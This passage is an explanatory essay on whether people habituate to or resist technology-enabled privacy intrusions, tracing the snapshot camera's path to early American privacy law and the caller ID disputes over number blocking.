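# Do societies get used to privacy violations made possible by technology, or push back?

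## What would count as getting used to a privacy violation, and what would count as pushing back?

New technologies have repeatedly made it easier to watch, identify or expose people. Sometimes the public comes to accept the new practice, sometimes people dislike it but give up fighting it, and sometimes their objections lead to a law. Radio-frequency identification (RFID), which uses small wireless tags to identify things and people, is a modest example of how hard it can be to tell which of these has happened. *Benetton on RFID and Privacy Worries* (Roberti, 2003) reports that in March 2003 the consumer group CASPIAN called for a boycott of Benetton over its plan to tag its clothes, fearing that the company would use the tags to secretly collect information on shoppers. Benetton ended the trial. Shops have since begun to tag individual items anyway, and according to Frith's *Radio-Frequency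 Identification*, the issue now gets a small fraction of the public attention it got then.

Shoppers may have got used to the tags, or given up, or never noticed them. Telling these apart takes a few definitions.

### Privacy norms and contextual integrity

A privacy norm is a shared expectation about who may learn, record or pass on which information about whom, and in which setting. Like other social norms, it includes a descriptive norm (what people commonly do) and an injunctive norm (what people think ought to be done). The two can differ for a long time. For example, many train passengers glance at a neighbour's phone screen, though most of them would call it rude.

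*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Helen Nissenbaum, 2004) gave the account of these norms that many legal scholars and computer scientists now use. On this account, information keeps its "contextual integrity" when it flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) describes a flow by the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", the condition under which the information passes from sender to recipient.

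Nissenbaum gives the example of a patient who tells a doctor about a heart problem, and the doctor sends the notes to a cardiologist. The patient is the subject, the doctor is the sender, the cardiologist is the recipient, the type of information is medical, and the condition is that it is shared in confidence and only as treatment requires. Hardly any patient minds this. If the doctor sold the same notes to a marketing company, only the recipient and the condition would change, but the patient would be shocked. Sorting information into "private" and "public" doesn't explain the difference, because the patient had already shared the notes in the acceptable case. It also leaves out much of what new technology changes. A camera that logs number plates changes who receives the information that a car was on a public street and how long they keep it, even though the car is no more visible than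 before.

When a technology is too new to have its own norms, Nissenbaum borrows them from the nearest older setting. On this approach, a search engine resembles a public library, so searches deserve the same confidentiality as borrowing records. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), points out that the comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. Getting a card at the local library meant handing over a driving licence, so if Google is a library, it could demand identification before every search. Google would in any case describe its users as consumers of a service. Diamantis is right that a great deal depends on the choice of comparison. We have to establish that there was a violation before asking whether people have got used to it, and the most stable baseline for that is probably the expectation people held just before the technology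 arrived, even if it was vague.

### Four outcomes and three measures

A practice that breaks a privacy norm can lead to four broad outcomes. In habituation, people object less because they have been exposed to the practice repeatedly. In resignation, they still object but have stopped resisting because they think resistance is useless. In a settlement, the technology stays but some uses of it are restricted. Under prohibition, the practice ends or at least continues only in secret. Three kinds of evidence can help show which outcome has occurred, since the evidence should differ from one outcome to another.

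| Outcome | What people say | What people do | What the law allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Objection falls, even in private and under direct questioning | They live with the technology and ignore an easy way out | The practice, with little demand for change |
| Resignation | Open complaint falls, but people still object in surveys and call resistance pointless | They behave as if they accepted it until an easy way out appears | The practice, against what many say they want |
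| Settlement | They object to some uses and accept others | They use the technology and shun or report its misuse | The technology, with limits on particular uses |
| Prohibition | Objection stays high | Few do it openly, and those who do lose standing | Nothing: the practice is illegal and someone enforces the ban |

The last two outcomes normally require pushback, which means action against a practice: shunning, refusal, lawsuits, cancelled contracts or laws. When pushback turns an objection into an enforceable right or prohibition, the objection has hardened. Not all pushback gets that far. A company may withdraw a product without any change in the law. A practice can be lawful because legislators considered and approved it, or because they never addressed it, so the right-hand column needs careful reading.

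Habituation and resignation are hard to tell apart. In both, the descriptive norm has changed, because people now do or tolerate the practice, and the law can look the same. Only in habituation has the injunctive norm, people's sense of what is acceptable, changed too.

Counting complaints does not distinguish people who have stopped minding a privacy violation from people who have only stopped complaining about it. Suppose a company installs software that logs every keystroke its 200 employees make, and forty of them complain in the first month but only two in the twelfth. The staff may have found that nothing bad came of the logging and stopped minding. Or the forty may have got no answer, decided that complaining was a waste of time, and still resent the software as much as they did on the first day. The angriest employees may also have quit, which would lower the count without changing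 anybody's mind. An anonymous survey would help, but a better test is to let employees switch the logging off without penalty and see how many do. Few would bother if they had stopped minding, but many would if they still resented it. The test would slightly undercount those who still mind, since people leave alone plenty of settings that they would like to change.

These outcomes also apply to particular uses of a technology rather than to the technology as a whole, so a single technology such as RFID can have several. Frith recounts that 39 privacy groups signed an open letter in 2004 against putting RFID tags in passports, but governments went ahead. Walmart tested a "smart shelf" that photographed customers as they picked up a tagged product, but chose not to deploy it after protests. At least four US states, California, North Dakota, Oklahoma and Wisconsin, outlawed the forced implanting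 of RFID chips in people.

### The privacy panic cycle

The fullest statement of the view that privacy fears fade is a September 2015 report by Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank. They described a "privacy panic cycle" in which privacy advocates make exaggerated claims about a new technology, journalists and politicians repeat them, and then people try the technology, find it useful and stop worrying.

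ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015) divides the cycle into four stages, with a turning point between each. During "Trusting Beginnings", few people have the technology and few worry about it. The "Point of Panic" comes when "privacy fundamentalists", a term Castro and McQuinn take from the privacy researcher Alan Westin, raise the alarm. The media and policymakers join in during "Rising Panic", which lasts until the "Height of Hysteria". Fears deflate once consumers use the technology and see its benefits. After the "Point of Practicality", most of the public has moved on.

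This is close to habituation, but Castro would not accept the phrase "getting used to a violation". On this view there was mostly no violation, and people learned from experience that they had been wrong about the danger. ITIF's *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates a 'Privacy Panic Cycle'* (2015) quotes Castro as saying that they "discover that the supposed privacy nightmare has not come to pass". The resulting advice to policymakers is to step in when there is clear harm and not to legislate based on polls. At the launch, Castro (2015), in *The Sky is Not Falling*, cited a 2014 survey as an example of a poll to be wary of. It found that 87% of consumers were concerned about the data that smart devices collect.

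Castro and McQuinn offer histories of the portable camera, the transistor and RFID as evidence. For RFID, they counted articles about its privacy risks in each two-year period from 2000 to 2015. They also placed newer technologies along the same curve, with facial recognition near the top, in effect predicting that objections to it would soon begin to fall.

An article count measures what editors find interesting. It can drop because readers are reassured, because they have given up, or because the story is old, so it has the same weakness as the complaints file. The timing is also a problem for the theory that fears fade as people gain experience of the technology. Frith notes that Google searches for RFID peaked around 2007, when shops and supply chains had only begun to use it, and that the protests died down well before the tags became common. Shoppers can hardly have lost their fears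 through experience with tags in shops. They may have encountered the technology elsewhere, in toll passes or travel cards, but Castro and McQuinn would need to show that this experience reduced their fears.

Tim Henwood made the most important reply in *Panic in Privacy City* (2015), a post on the website of New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, suggesting that people's fear may have prevented the outcome they feared. Businesses learn from each scare what the dangers are and design products to avoid them, legislators write rules, and fear then falls because there is less to fear. This explanation fits RFID about as well as the panic cycle does. Protesters stopped two retail trials, and the industry's main trade publication added a regular column on preserving privacy. Frith thinks that frightened companies may have built stronger safeguards, which would explain why there was no major retail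 scandal in the following decade. Frith also suggests a gloomier explanation, that phones and browsing histories now yield so much data that a tag in a jumper seems quaint, and concludes that nobody can know which is right.

Henwood does not prove the point for any single technology, but the order of events gives some evidence about it. If fear drops before any safeguard appears, Castro's explanation looks more plausible. If it drops only after a company has withdrawn the worst use or a legislature has banned it, Henwood's does. And if a feared practice was feasible and profitable but still did not happen, something must have prevented it. Castro and McQuinn partly concede this when they write that "social norms dissuade many practices that are feasible but undesirable". People objecting loudly is one plausible source of those norms.

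Adam Thierer of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who spoke at the launch, welcomed the report but found a different gap. He wrote in Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on "Privacy Panics"* (2015) that it never specifies what harm would be serious enough to justify alarm. Without that threshold, the claim that the harms "never materialized" is hard to check. According to ITIF's own account of the event, the speakers generally agreed that government uses of technology call for more care than commercial ones, and one panellist worried that officials would cite the report to excuse their own privacy violations. Even the report's supporters treated the panic cycle mainly as a theory about consumer products, which people can decline to buy, so it is less useful for understanding police cameras.

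Castro has since applied the cycle to AI. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) urged policymakers to pause new rules aimed at generative AI until the "hysteria" subsides. If Henwood is right, this advice is partly self-defeating, because new rules help fear subside. Later that year, Castro (2023) told a US Senate forum that concerns also fade as courts clarify existing law and businesses respond to the public, which is much closer to Henwood's position than the 2015 version was. In the same statement, he asked Congress for a general privacy law and for penalties covering faked intimate images, which in the table's terms would be a settlement that includes a prohibition.

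### "Get over it"

Two technology executives became famous for saying the change had already happened. At a product launch in January 1999, Scott McNealy, then head of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called consumer privacy a "red herring" and told reporters, "You have zero privacy anyway. Get over it." In *Sun and Privacy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (1999) added the comment "Wow" when he forwarded the report of McNealy's remarks to a mailing list the next day.

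McNealy made a claim about what companies could already find out, then gave some advice. McNealy didn't say that people had stopped minding, and "get over it" only makes sense addressed to people who still mind, so it reads best as advice to resign themselves. McNealy also still objected to some losses of privacy. In a later interview with Computerworld, McNealy was relaxed about Google and AT&T holding personal information, since a customer can always switch provider, but said "It scares me to death" that the tax authority or the National Security Agency might know about a citizen's personal life. That is a privacy norm in Nissenbaum's sense, because the objection depends on who receives the information.

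Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made the stronger claim at an awards ceremony in San Francisco on 8 January 2010. According to eWeek's *Facebook CEO*, he said that people had "really gotten comfortable" sharing more information, more openly and with more people, and that the social norm had "evolved over time". Headlines reported this as an announcement that privacy was dead. Laboratorium's *Things Mark Zuckerberg Has Not Said* (2010) used the transcript to show that he never said that.

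Even the accurate version has problems as evidence. About a month earlier, according to Dark Reading, Facebook had opened its users' status updates to the entire web unless they changed the setting. So Zuckerberg was describing a norm that Facebook was changing, and some of the new openness came from a default that users had not chosen. He also inferred what people approved of from what they did. An essay in The New York Review of Books cites a 2006 survey of 64 students at the Rochester Institute of Technology, who wanted to keep their information private but did not seem to realise that Facebook was a public space. The sample is tiny and comes from one campus, but it is enough to show that people can share a great deal without having accepted that strangers may read it.

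### Adaptation as the danger, and objection as law

Other writers agree with Zuckerberg that people adapt, but think everyone should worry about it. Diamantis argues that people notice and resist abrupt changes in how information flows, but that companies avoid this resistance by moving in small steps. No step departs far enough from current practice for anyone to sue over it, each becomes the benchmark for the next, and a court ruling in the company's favour may settle the matter for good. Contextual integrity offers little protection because it takes its standards from existing norms. Nissenbaum has acknowledged this problem, and hopes that settings such as medicine and friendship are stable enough to resist such gradual change.

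Diamantis reaches this conclusion by imagining how neutral judges would apply the theory, so it is a prediction without actual cases to support it. It can be tested, though. If Diamantis is right, the speed and visibility of a change should matter more than how intrusive it ends up being, and a quiet, gradual technology should meet less pushback than a milder one that arrives all at once. What Diamantis calls adaptation could be habituation or resignation, and the argument works equally well with either. The difference matters a lot for predicting what people would do if they were offered a way to avoid the intrusion.

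The remaining view is that people keep objecting and their objections eventually become law. The New York Review of Books essay uses a series of American examples to dispute the claim that privacy is obsolete. The first is the 1890 article in which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis responded to the camera and the tabloid press by arguing for a legal right to privacy. In the 1960s, the public fiercely resisted a proposal to combine records from the tax, census, Social Security and other agencies. In 1974, after Watergate, Congress passed the Privacy Act, which was meant to let people see and correct their government records and to stop federal agencies from sharing them without consent.

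However, the Act had many exemptions, and the record-keeping kept growing. By 2018 the Department of Homeland Security alone held fingerprint information on 220 million people. Americans had objected to government files for decades and won a law, but the files were larger than ever, so a statute on its own is weak evidence that anyone is collecting less information.

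## What happened after the snapshot camera?

The snapshot camera is one of the few cases old enough to follow from the first complaints to an enforceable right. It also appears on both sides of the argument. Castro and McQuinn count the portable camera among the panics that faded, while The New York Review of Books essay lists Warren and Brandeis first among its privacy victories. Both can be partly right, because people reacted very differently to different uses of a photograph.

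### A camera anyone could use

For most of the nineteenth century it was hard to photograph people against their will. Smithsonian magazine's *The Invention of the “Snapshot” Changed the Way We Viewed the World* describes sitters holding still for half a minute or more, usually in a studio. The privacy scholar Ryan Calo points out in the article that they had to cooperate as well as consent. Because hardly anybody could take a secret photograph, there was little need for a privacy norm about them.

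George Eastman received a patent for the Kodak on 4 September 1888, according to American Heritage's *1888 One Hundred Years Ago* (2024). It was a small box that came loaded with film for 100 pictures and required almost no skill. When the film ran out, the owner posted the whole camera to Eastman's factory in Rochester, New York, where workers developed the pictures and loaded a new roll. At $25, it was still a camera for the comfortable middle class. The Brownie, which Eastman brought out in 1900 and marketed to children, cost $1.

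Eastman had sold over 100,000 Kodaks by 1896, according to History News Network, and 1.2 million cameras by 1905, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight*. Estimates of how many people used them are less reliable. One of the two Smithsonian articles says a third of American households had a camera by 1905, and the other says nearly a third of the population had taken up photography. Both figures look high. The country had about 16 million households in 1900, so a third would be more than five million, and other manufacturers would have had to sell several times as many cameras as Eastman did. Still, well over a million cameras in seventeen years was a large change from when people went to studios to be photographed.

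### Kodak fiends

People who photographed everything and everyone soon became known as "Kodak fiends". Some of the mockery was harmless, such as stories of fiends so absorbed in their cameras that they missed their trains. The serious complaints were mostly about men photographing women, particularly at the seaside. In July 1891 the founder of Asbury Park, a resort in New Jersey, banned Kodaks from the beach and told the police to arrest anyone they caught taking a picture. Even the *American Journal of Photography*, a magazine for photographers, called the practice "a regular nuisance" when it covered the ban that September. It reported that the ban delighted women, many of whom had given up bathing for fear of ending up in somebody's album. The item is reproduced on Luminous-Lint, a website on the history of photography.

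Other places had bans too. Boing Boing's *Cameraphone hysteria recapitulates portable camera hysteria of 1888* (2004) quotes a PBS history that mentions a notice forbidding Kodaks at one beach resort and a temporary ban at the Washington Monument. The monument's ban seems to have been short, because the monument opened to the public only in October 1888, and an 1891 clipping in the George Eastman Museum's *Newspaper article regarding S. A. Grant, Acting Secretary of War* concerns official permission to use Kodaks there. Beach bans lasted longer, or at least recurred, since the George Eastman Museum's *Article regarding Kodak photography being forbidden at beach* is a clipping from about 1894.

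Some people responded with force. In Britain, young men reportedly formed a "Vigilance Association" to thrash men who photographed women coming out of the sea. An American writer described women on a train trying to smash a voyeur's Kodak. Reginald Vanderbilt, of the railway family, horsewhipped a man for allegedly taking his picture without permission. In "Kodakers Lying in Wait," quoted by History News Network, the historian Robert Mensel found that many people felt "a profound sense of exposure and violation" when someone photographed them or when they discovered their picture on sale. Camera advertisers likened photography to hunting and often showed men taking "shots" of unsuspecting women.

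People also faked photographs from the beginning. In 1888, the year the Kodak went on sale, the Brooklyn Daily Eagle reported that the anti-obscenity campaigner Anthony Comstock had arrested an amateur photographer for selling doctored pictures. According to Smithsonian magazine, the pictures showed "the heads of innocent women on the undraped bodies of other females". Software can now make such images in seconds, but the photographer made them by hand. Comstock presumably relied on obscenity law, since no American court had yet recognised a right to privacy. Obscenity law protected public morals, so it could punish the seller but gave the women no claim of their own.

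The tone of the newspapers is a poor measure of public feeling. They told readers to "beware the Kodak" and called it a deadly weapon, but they also paid twice as much for secret pictures of famous people as for studio portraits. The beach bans and women's decisions to stay out of the water are better evidence, because they required people to give something up.

### The argument of "The Right to Privacy"

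In *The Right to Privacy*, Warren and Brandeis (1890) argued that judges could already protect people from unwanted publicity without a new statute. No court had clearly recognised a right to privacy, so they inferred it from decisions that judges had explained in other ways.

In "The Right to Privacy" (1890), Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis began with the growth of the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. It had first protected people from blows, then from the threat of a blow, then from noise and smells, and then from damage to their reputation. Property had likewise grown from land and cattle to include writings and trade secrets. They argued that protection from the camera and the gossip column was the next step.

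Warren and Brandeis thought invasions of privacy only superficially resembled libel and slander. The law of libel and slander compensates people whose standing falls in the eyes of others. Warren and Brandeis were concerned with injury to a person's own feelings, which even a true report could cause, and the common law did not compensate hurt feelings by themselves.

Warren and Brandeis found a better starting point in the right over unpublished writings and works of art. The author of a private letter could stop anyone from printing it, however dull it was. This right was separate from copyright, which protects the profits from publishing. Judges usually called it a form of property, but Warren and Brandeis argued that property could not explain how far it reached. Suppose a man's diary records that he and his wife ate dinner apart one evening. On their reading of the law, nobody may publish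 the entry, and nobody who got hold of the diary may publish the fact either. They reasoned that the law must be protecting the domestic event, since the wording has no value. They relied heavily on *Prince Albert v. Strange* (1849), in which an English court blocked a catalogue describing etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure, even though the descriptions did not copy the etchings. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the real principle was "that of an inviolate personality".

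Judges had sometimes relied on contract and confidence to protect privacy. In *Pollard v. Photographic Co.* (1888), an English judge stopped a photographer from exhibiting a customer's portrait or selling copies of it, because taking the commission implied a promise not to. Warren and Brandeis argued that contract had been enough while a photographer needed a willing sitter. Now that strangers could take pictures "surreptitiously", without any contract with the person photographed, the law needed a right that held against everyone. They reasoned that if the law protected a trivial letter, it should also protect a person's appearance, sayings, acts and relationships.

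Warren and Brandeis's argument is probably weakest where it extends the protection of a diary to a person's face. A diarist keeps the diary at home, whereas a woman on a beach lets everyone there see her. Their partial answer was that showing something to a few people for a limited purpose does not count as publishing it, but they did not say how that would work in a crowd.

"The Right to Privacy" set several limits on the right it proposed. The right would not stop anyone from publishing matters of public interest, so a newspaper could mention the speech impediment of a would-be congressman but not that of a "modest and retiring individual". It would not cover statements made in court, in a legislature or in other settings that libel law already protected. It would probably not cover spoken gossip, unless the gossip caused some specific loss. It would end once people published the facts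 themselves or agreed to their publication. But a publisher could not defend itself by proving that the story was true or published without malice. Victims could sue for damages and, in a few cases, get an injunction. Criminal penalties would need a statute.

Nearly all of these rules concern publication. A man who secretly photographed bathers and kept the pictures in an album would probably have been safe under them, though he was the sort of person the women at Asbury Park worried about.

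### The press or the camera?

Most of the anger in *The Right to Privacy* is directed at newspapers. The paper has a long paragraph accusing the press of turning gossip into a trade and lowering public morals, but only a handful of sentences that mention cameras, usually alongside newspapers or other modern devices. It calls preventing the publication of a private person's portrait "the simplest case", and describes protecting people from press discussion of their private affairs as "more important and far-reaching".

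Glancy (1979), in *The Invention of the Right to Privacy*, agrees that newspapers were the main target. Glancy treats the camera as one of several inventions that made people easier to observe, along with the telephone, the telegraph, sound recording and cheaper window glass. The immediate trigger was apparently Warren's irritation at finding details of his family's home life in the society pages of papers such as the *Saturday Evening Gazette*. Warren had been married for only seven years when the article came out, so the popular story that he was reacting to coverage of his daughter's wedding can't be true. The legal scholar William Prosser helped to spread that story in 1960, and in the version recounted in a review on H-Soz-Kult, a website for historians, photographers intruded on the ceremony.

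Historians disagree about how much the camera itself mattered. In *The Known Citizen*, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, Sarah Igo writes that the urge to peer into other people's affairs was "an age-old feature of village life" and had never gone away. On this view, the Kodak gave people another way to do what they had long done.

Lake (2019), in *Disembodied Data and Corporeal Violation*, argues that the first right to privacy in the common law world came from cases in which women contested pictures of their faces and bodies. Men of the period, she says, mostly used "privacy" to protect their reputations from the press. She thinks the usual account leaves these women out because it focuses on the lawyers Warren and Brandeis and the gossip columns. In an early case, in June 1890, six months before Warren and Brandeis published, the actress Marion Manola asked a New York court to stop the use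 of a photograph of her on stage in tights. She said the defendants had taken it secretly from a theatre box with a flash. Nobody turned up to oppose her, and she won a permanent injunction.

The H-Soz-Kult reviewer praised Lake's archival work, but complained that Lake hardly looked at what lawyers were writing about privacy in law journals at the time. The criticism is fair, because judges in the later cases discussed Warren and Brandeis at length. Even so, Lake is surely right about who was suing. *Kodak Camera* (Lake, 2019) claims only that the Kodak "intensified debates" about unauthorised pictures and "contributed" to the recognition of a right. The cases that followed suggest that its influence was about that limited.

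### Roberson and the New York statute

Abigail Roberson was a 17-year-old orphan from Rochester, the city where Eastman made his cameras. *A Teen Girl's Stolen Photo Sparked America's First Battle Over Image Rights* (Gandhi, 2026) recounts that she had a portrait taken at a local studio for her own use. Months later, at a neighbour's house, she found it on a bag of flour. The Franklin Mills Company had circulated about 25,000 copies under the words "Flour of the Family", and they hung in shops, warehouses and saloons. According to her complaint, people who recognised her jeered at her, and the shock made her ill enough to need a doctor. She sued the mill and the printer for $15,000 and an injunction.

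Two lower courts sided with Roberson, but on 27 June 1902 New York's highest court ruled against her by four votes to three. In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co*, Chief Judge Parker (1902) reviewed the English cases and found that all of them rested on property, contract or trust, as the judges who decided them had said. He also saw no way to limit the right she claimed. If Roberson could win, so could anyone who disliked a written description, a spoken insult or a picture taken on the street by "an impertinent individual with a camera". He didn't think judges could separate public figures from private ones either, since an inventor seeks fame no more than a banker does. However, he thought a legislature could draw arbitrary lines, and suggested it could ban the use of a person's name or picture in advertising without consent.

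Judge Gray, who wrote the dissent and was Roberson's strongest defender, was resigned to the snapshot itself. He called taking someone's picture without consent "a species of aggression" but conceded that it was "an irremediable and irrepressible feature of the social evolution". He wanted the law to forbid companies from using such pictures for profit in advertisements.

The ruling caused an uproar, and the New York Times and other papers condemned it. At its next session, in 1903, the state legislature prohibited using a person's name or likeness for advertising or trade without written consent, which is very close to what Parker had proposed. That statute is still the core of New York privacy law. According to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, the state's courts still recognise no common-law right to privacy, and the constitution strongly protects news photography.

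While campaigning for the 1904 Democratic presidential nomination, which he won, Parker complained of being "everlastingly afraid that I shall be snapped by some fellow with a camera", and claimed a right to stand about without that worry. Roberson publicly reminded him that he had no such right. The new statute did not help him either, because it covered the use of pictures in advertising and trade, not press photography.

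### Pavesich, and a right without a statute

Georgia's judges went further than New York's. Paolo Pavesich, an artist, found his picture in an advertisement in the *Atlanta Constitution*, beside that of a shabby, sickly-looking man. In the caption, Pavesich recommended life insurance from New England Mutual, and the sickly man regretted never buying any. Pavesich had no policy with the company and had never said this. An agent had got the negative from a photographer without Pavesich's consent. Pavesich sued for $25,000, and a trial judge dismissed the case.

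On 3 March 1905, the Supreme Court of Georgia unanimously reversed that decision in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* Justice Cobb conceded that no court before 1890 had based a decision on a right to privacy. He held that the right existed anyway, as part of the personal liberty derived from natural law and protected by the state and federal constitutions. He rejected Parker's reasoning and adopted Gray's. Parker had worried about hard cases, and Cobb replied that every right has them and that judges and juries settle them all the time. Pavesich could recover damages without proving financial loss.

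Cobb also explained that people can give up part of their right to privacy. A candidate for office opens their private life to scrutiny, but only as far as it bears on their fitness for the job. The right "may be waived for one purpose and still asserted for another", and a person can give it up to some people while keeping it against others. Nissenbaum would argue something quite close to this a century later, that privacy depends on who receives the information and for what purpose, as well as on the information itself. Cobb held that free speech limits the right to privacy, but that using a man's face in an insurance advertisement without his consent is not an exercise of free speech.

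Other states gradually followed Georgia, though Rhode Island and Washington at first sided with Parker. By 1960, Prosser could sort hundreds of cases into four kinds of wrong: intruding on someone's seclusion, disclosing embarrassing private facts, putting someone in a false light, and using their name or likeness for gain. Warren and Brandeis had proposed one right, mostly against publication, and later judges developed the rest, though people often credit the two men with all four.

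### What became ordinary and what became unlawful

Appearing in other people's photographs became ordinary, and people began to behave with the camera in mind. Brides planned their weddings to look good in pictures, and "snapshooting", a game of tag in which one player chased the others with a camera, became a craze. A well-known photograph shows a young Franklin Roosevelt hiding behind a relative during a game.

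This looks like habituation, and for ordinary snapshots it probably was. Many of the people who might have objected now owned cameras themselves. The timing also fits habituation, at least at the Washington Monument, where officials relented more than a decade before New York passed its statute. However, there were no opinion polls, and there are signs that people had not fully accepted snapshots. In 1900 the *Ladies' Home Journal* complained that the manners of the "kodaker" had not kept up with the Kodak. Gray sounded resigned in 1902, and Parker was still complaining in 1904. Amateurs may also have learned from beach bans and the occasional horsewhipping whom to leave alone, in which case people objected less partly because amateurs gave them less reason to. It isn't possible to say how much habituation, resignation and better behavior each contributed.

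Americans kept objecting to the commercial use of their photographs. They were angriest about it in 1902, after the Roberson ruling. The Kodak had been out for fourteen years by then and they had more experience of cameras than ever before, so familiarity with a technology doesn't wear down every objection to it. The anger led to a statute and then to a right that judges would enforce. The overall settlement was rather lopsided, though. Smithsonian magazine notes that the early right dealt with profiting from someone's likeness and left the exposure itself mostly alone. Advertisers had to ask permission, but the women at Asbury Park still had to rely on a local ban.

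The Kodak played a smaller part in the legal changes than its reputation suggests. Roberson sat for her portrait in a studio, and Pavesich's picture came from a photographer's negative. Manola said her picture was taken secretly, but one of the men she sued was a photographer and the other managed her theatre company. None of these cases was about an amateur with a Kodak. Cheap printing and the growth of advertising contributed at least as much as the hand-held camera to the abuse that the law eventually banned.

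This affects how long the right seems to have taken. Counting from the Kodak's patent, New York's statute took about fifteen years and *Pavesich* took sixteen and a half. Manola got her injunction in less than two, but nobody contested it, so it did little to establish a right for anyone else. For the statute, though, it is more natural to count from when companies began putting strangers' photographs in advertisements on a large scale. Photographs started to replace older kinds of illustration in advertising around 1900, which would make the delay about three years. The delay looks much longer if it is counted from when people first wanted a remedy, because Warren and Brandeis wrote in 1890 that people had felt "for years" that the law should address the unauthorised circulation of portraits. Fifteen years is the right figure for the Kodak, but a forecaster who wants to know how quickly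 the law responds to a particular abuse should probably count from when that abuse became common.

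## How did caller ID go from being struck down in court to being ordinary?

Before the late 1980s, Americans answering the phone at home usually had to say hello to find out who was calling. Caller ID changed that in under ten years. A telephone company started selling it in New Jersey, a Pennsylvania court ruled it unlawful in 1990, and by the summer of 1996 customers in every state could buy it. Much of the public got used to it, but regulators had also let callers hide their numbers, and a great many Californians did.

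### Two privacy claims over one number

*U.S. Telecommunications Privacy Policy and Caller ID* (Lee, 1993) explains that caller ID used a new channel, which telephone companies were installing to carry information about calls separately from the calls themselves. The caller's local exchange sent their number along this channel to the recipient's exchange. If the recipient subscribed to caller ID, their exchange passed the number on during the first silence between rings, and a small display unit showed it. The unit cost $60 to $80, and the service cost $6 to $10 a month.

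In Nissenbaum's terms, caller ID changed only who received the information. The telephone company already had the caller's number, and now the person being called got it too.

Supporters of caller ID wanted to screen their calls and frighten off obscene callers. Opponents worried that it would reveal the numbers of women phoning from shelters and people calling confidential hotlines, and that businesses would collect callers' numbers and sell them. Both sides said they were defending privacy. Patricia Worthy, who chaired the utility regulator in Washington, DC, argued in *State Perspectives* (1990) that the real issue was who controlled the caller's number.

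At a Senate hearing in August 1990, Janlori Goldman of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said that the competing interests in the dispute "are most often held by the same people", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Senators Weigh Rules on Phone Caller ID*. Most people wanted caller ID when they thought about receiving calls, but wanted to hide their own numbers when they thought about making them. A woman on the beach at Asbury Park gained nothing from a stranger's Kodak, whereas almost everyone with a telephone could benefit from caller ID on some calls and be identified by it on others.

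Polling from the time fits this. In a 1990 Harris survey for the credit bureau Equifax, which Lee cites, 48% of the public wanted caller ID with blocking, 27% wanted to outlaw it and 23% wanted no limits on it. Respondents thought, by 55% to 43%, that companies should offer caller ID. Few Americans could have used it by then, so most of its supporters had not learned to like it by using it.

### Barasch

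Lee dates the first caller ID service, in New Jersey, to 1987. *Critics Hope to Disconnect New Technology That Displays Caller's Phone Number*, a January 1990 Los Angeles Times article, says the service had been available there "on a limited basis" since October 1988, so Lee's date may refer to a trial. Regulators in New Jersey, Maryland, Virginia and West Virginia approved the service with few or no objections. California had already passed a law forbidding it unless callers could block their numbers.

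In June 1989, Bell of Pennsylvania applied to offer caller ID without letting callers block their numbers. An administrative law judge recommended letting every caller do so. The state's Public Utility Commission rejected this advice in November and allowed blocking only for domestic violence agencies, their at-risk staff, law enforcement, and people the police certified as in danger. David Barasch, the state's consumer advocate, appealed, as did the ACLU and a coalition against domestic violence.

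The challengers won in the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania on 30 May 1990. In *Barasch v. Public Utility Com'n* (1990), Judge Smith began with the state's wiretap law, which banned using a "trap and trace device" without a court order. The law defined this as a device that captures the originating number of an incoming call, which fairly describes a caller ID box. The law made an exception if "the user" of the telephone service consented. Bell argued that the subscriber was the user and had consented by buying the service. Smith replied that the caller was also a user.

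Smith also held that caller ID violated constitutional rights to privacy. Pennsylvania's courts had already ruled that the numbers people dial are as private as what they say. A constitutional right normally restrains only the government, but Smith reasoned that the commission had become responsible for the service by approving it and writing its blocking rules. Bell pointed out that callers could stay anonymous by using a payphone for 25 cents or an operator for $1.20, but Smith thought this absurd.

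Smith also held that blocking would not make the service legal, even if Bell offered it to everyone. Some people would not hear about it, some could not afford it if Bell charged, and others would forget to use it in an emergency. Judge Pellegrini thought the court should not have ruled on the constitutional question, but agreed that caller ID broke the wiretap law, even with blocking. The law required consent from everyone on the call, and Pellegrini would not infer consent from a caller's failure to use blocking.

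On 18 March 1992, in *Barasch v. Bell Telephone Co*, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania agreed that caller ID broke the wiretap law. According to Lee, it declined to rule on the constitutional question. This made the decision much less durable, because legislators can amend a wiretap statute by an ordinary vote. The Texas utility commission had also found that caller ID broke the wiretap law, but the state's legislature legalised it in 1993 on condition that companies offered blocking. By 1996, Bell Atlantic was sending its Pennsylvania customers instructions for blocking their numbers.

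The victory for callers in *Barasch* did little to slow the spread of caller ID outside Pennsylvania. A South Carolina judge upheld a similar service in November 1990, and the state's supreme court agreed in October 1991. Companies offered caller ID in about 39 states by late 1993 and in 47 by January 1996.

### Why the default mattered

The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* describes the two kinds of blocking that regulators settled on. With per-call blocking, a caller's number appears unless they dial *67 before the call. With per-line blocking, the number stays hidden on every call unless they dial *82 first. With either kind, the telephone company still receives the number, along with a marker that keeps the other exchange from displaying it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates calls between states, chose two different codes so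 that people on blocked lines wouldn't reveal their numbers by accident, as they might have if *67 had switched blocking both on and off (*Rules and Policies Regarding Calling Number Identification Service*, 1997).

Per-call and per-line blocking both let callers hide or reveal their number on any call, but they differ in what happens when a caller forgets. A woman who has left a violent husband may still have to phone him about their children. With per-call blocking, forgetting once would give him her new number, whereas with per-line blocking, the worst result of forgetting is that he doesn't pick up.

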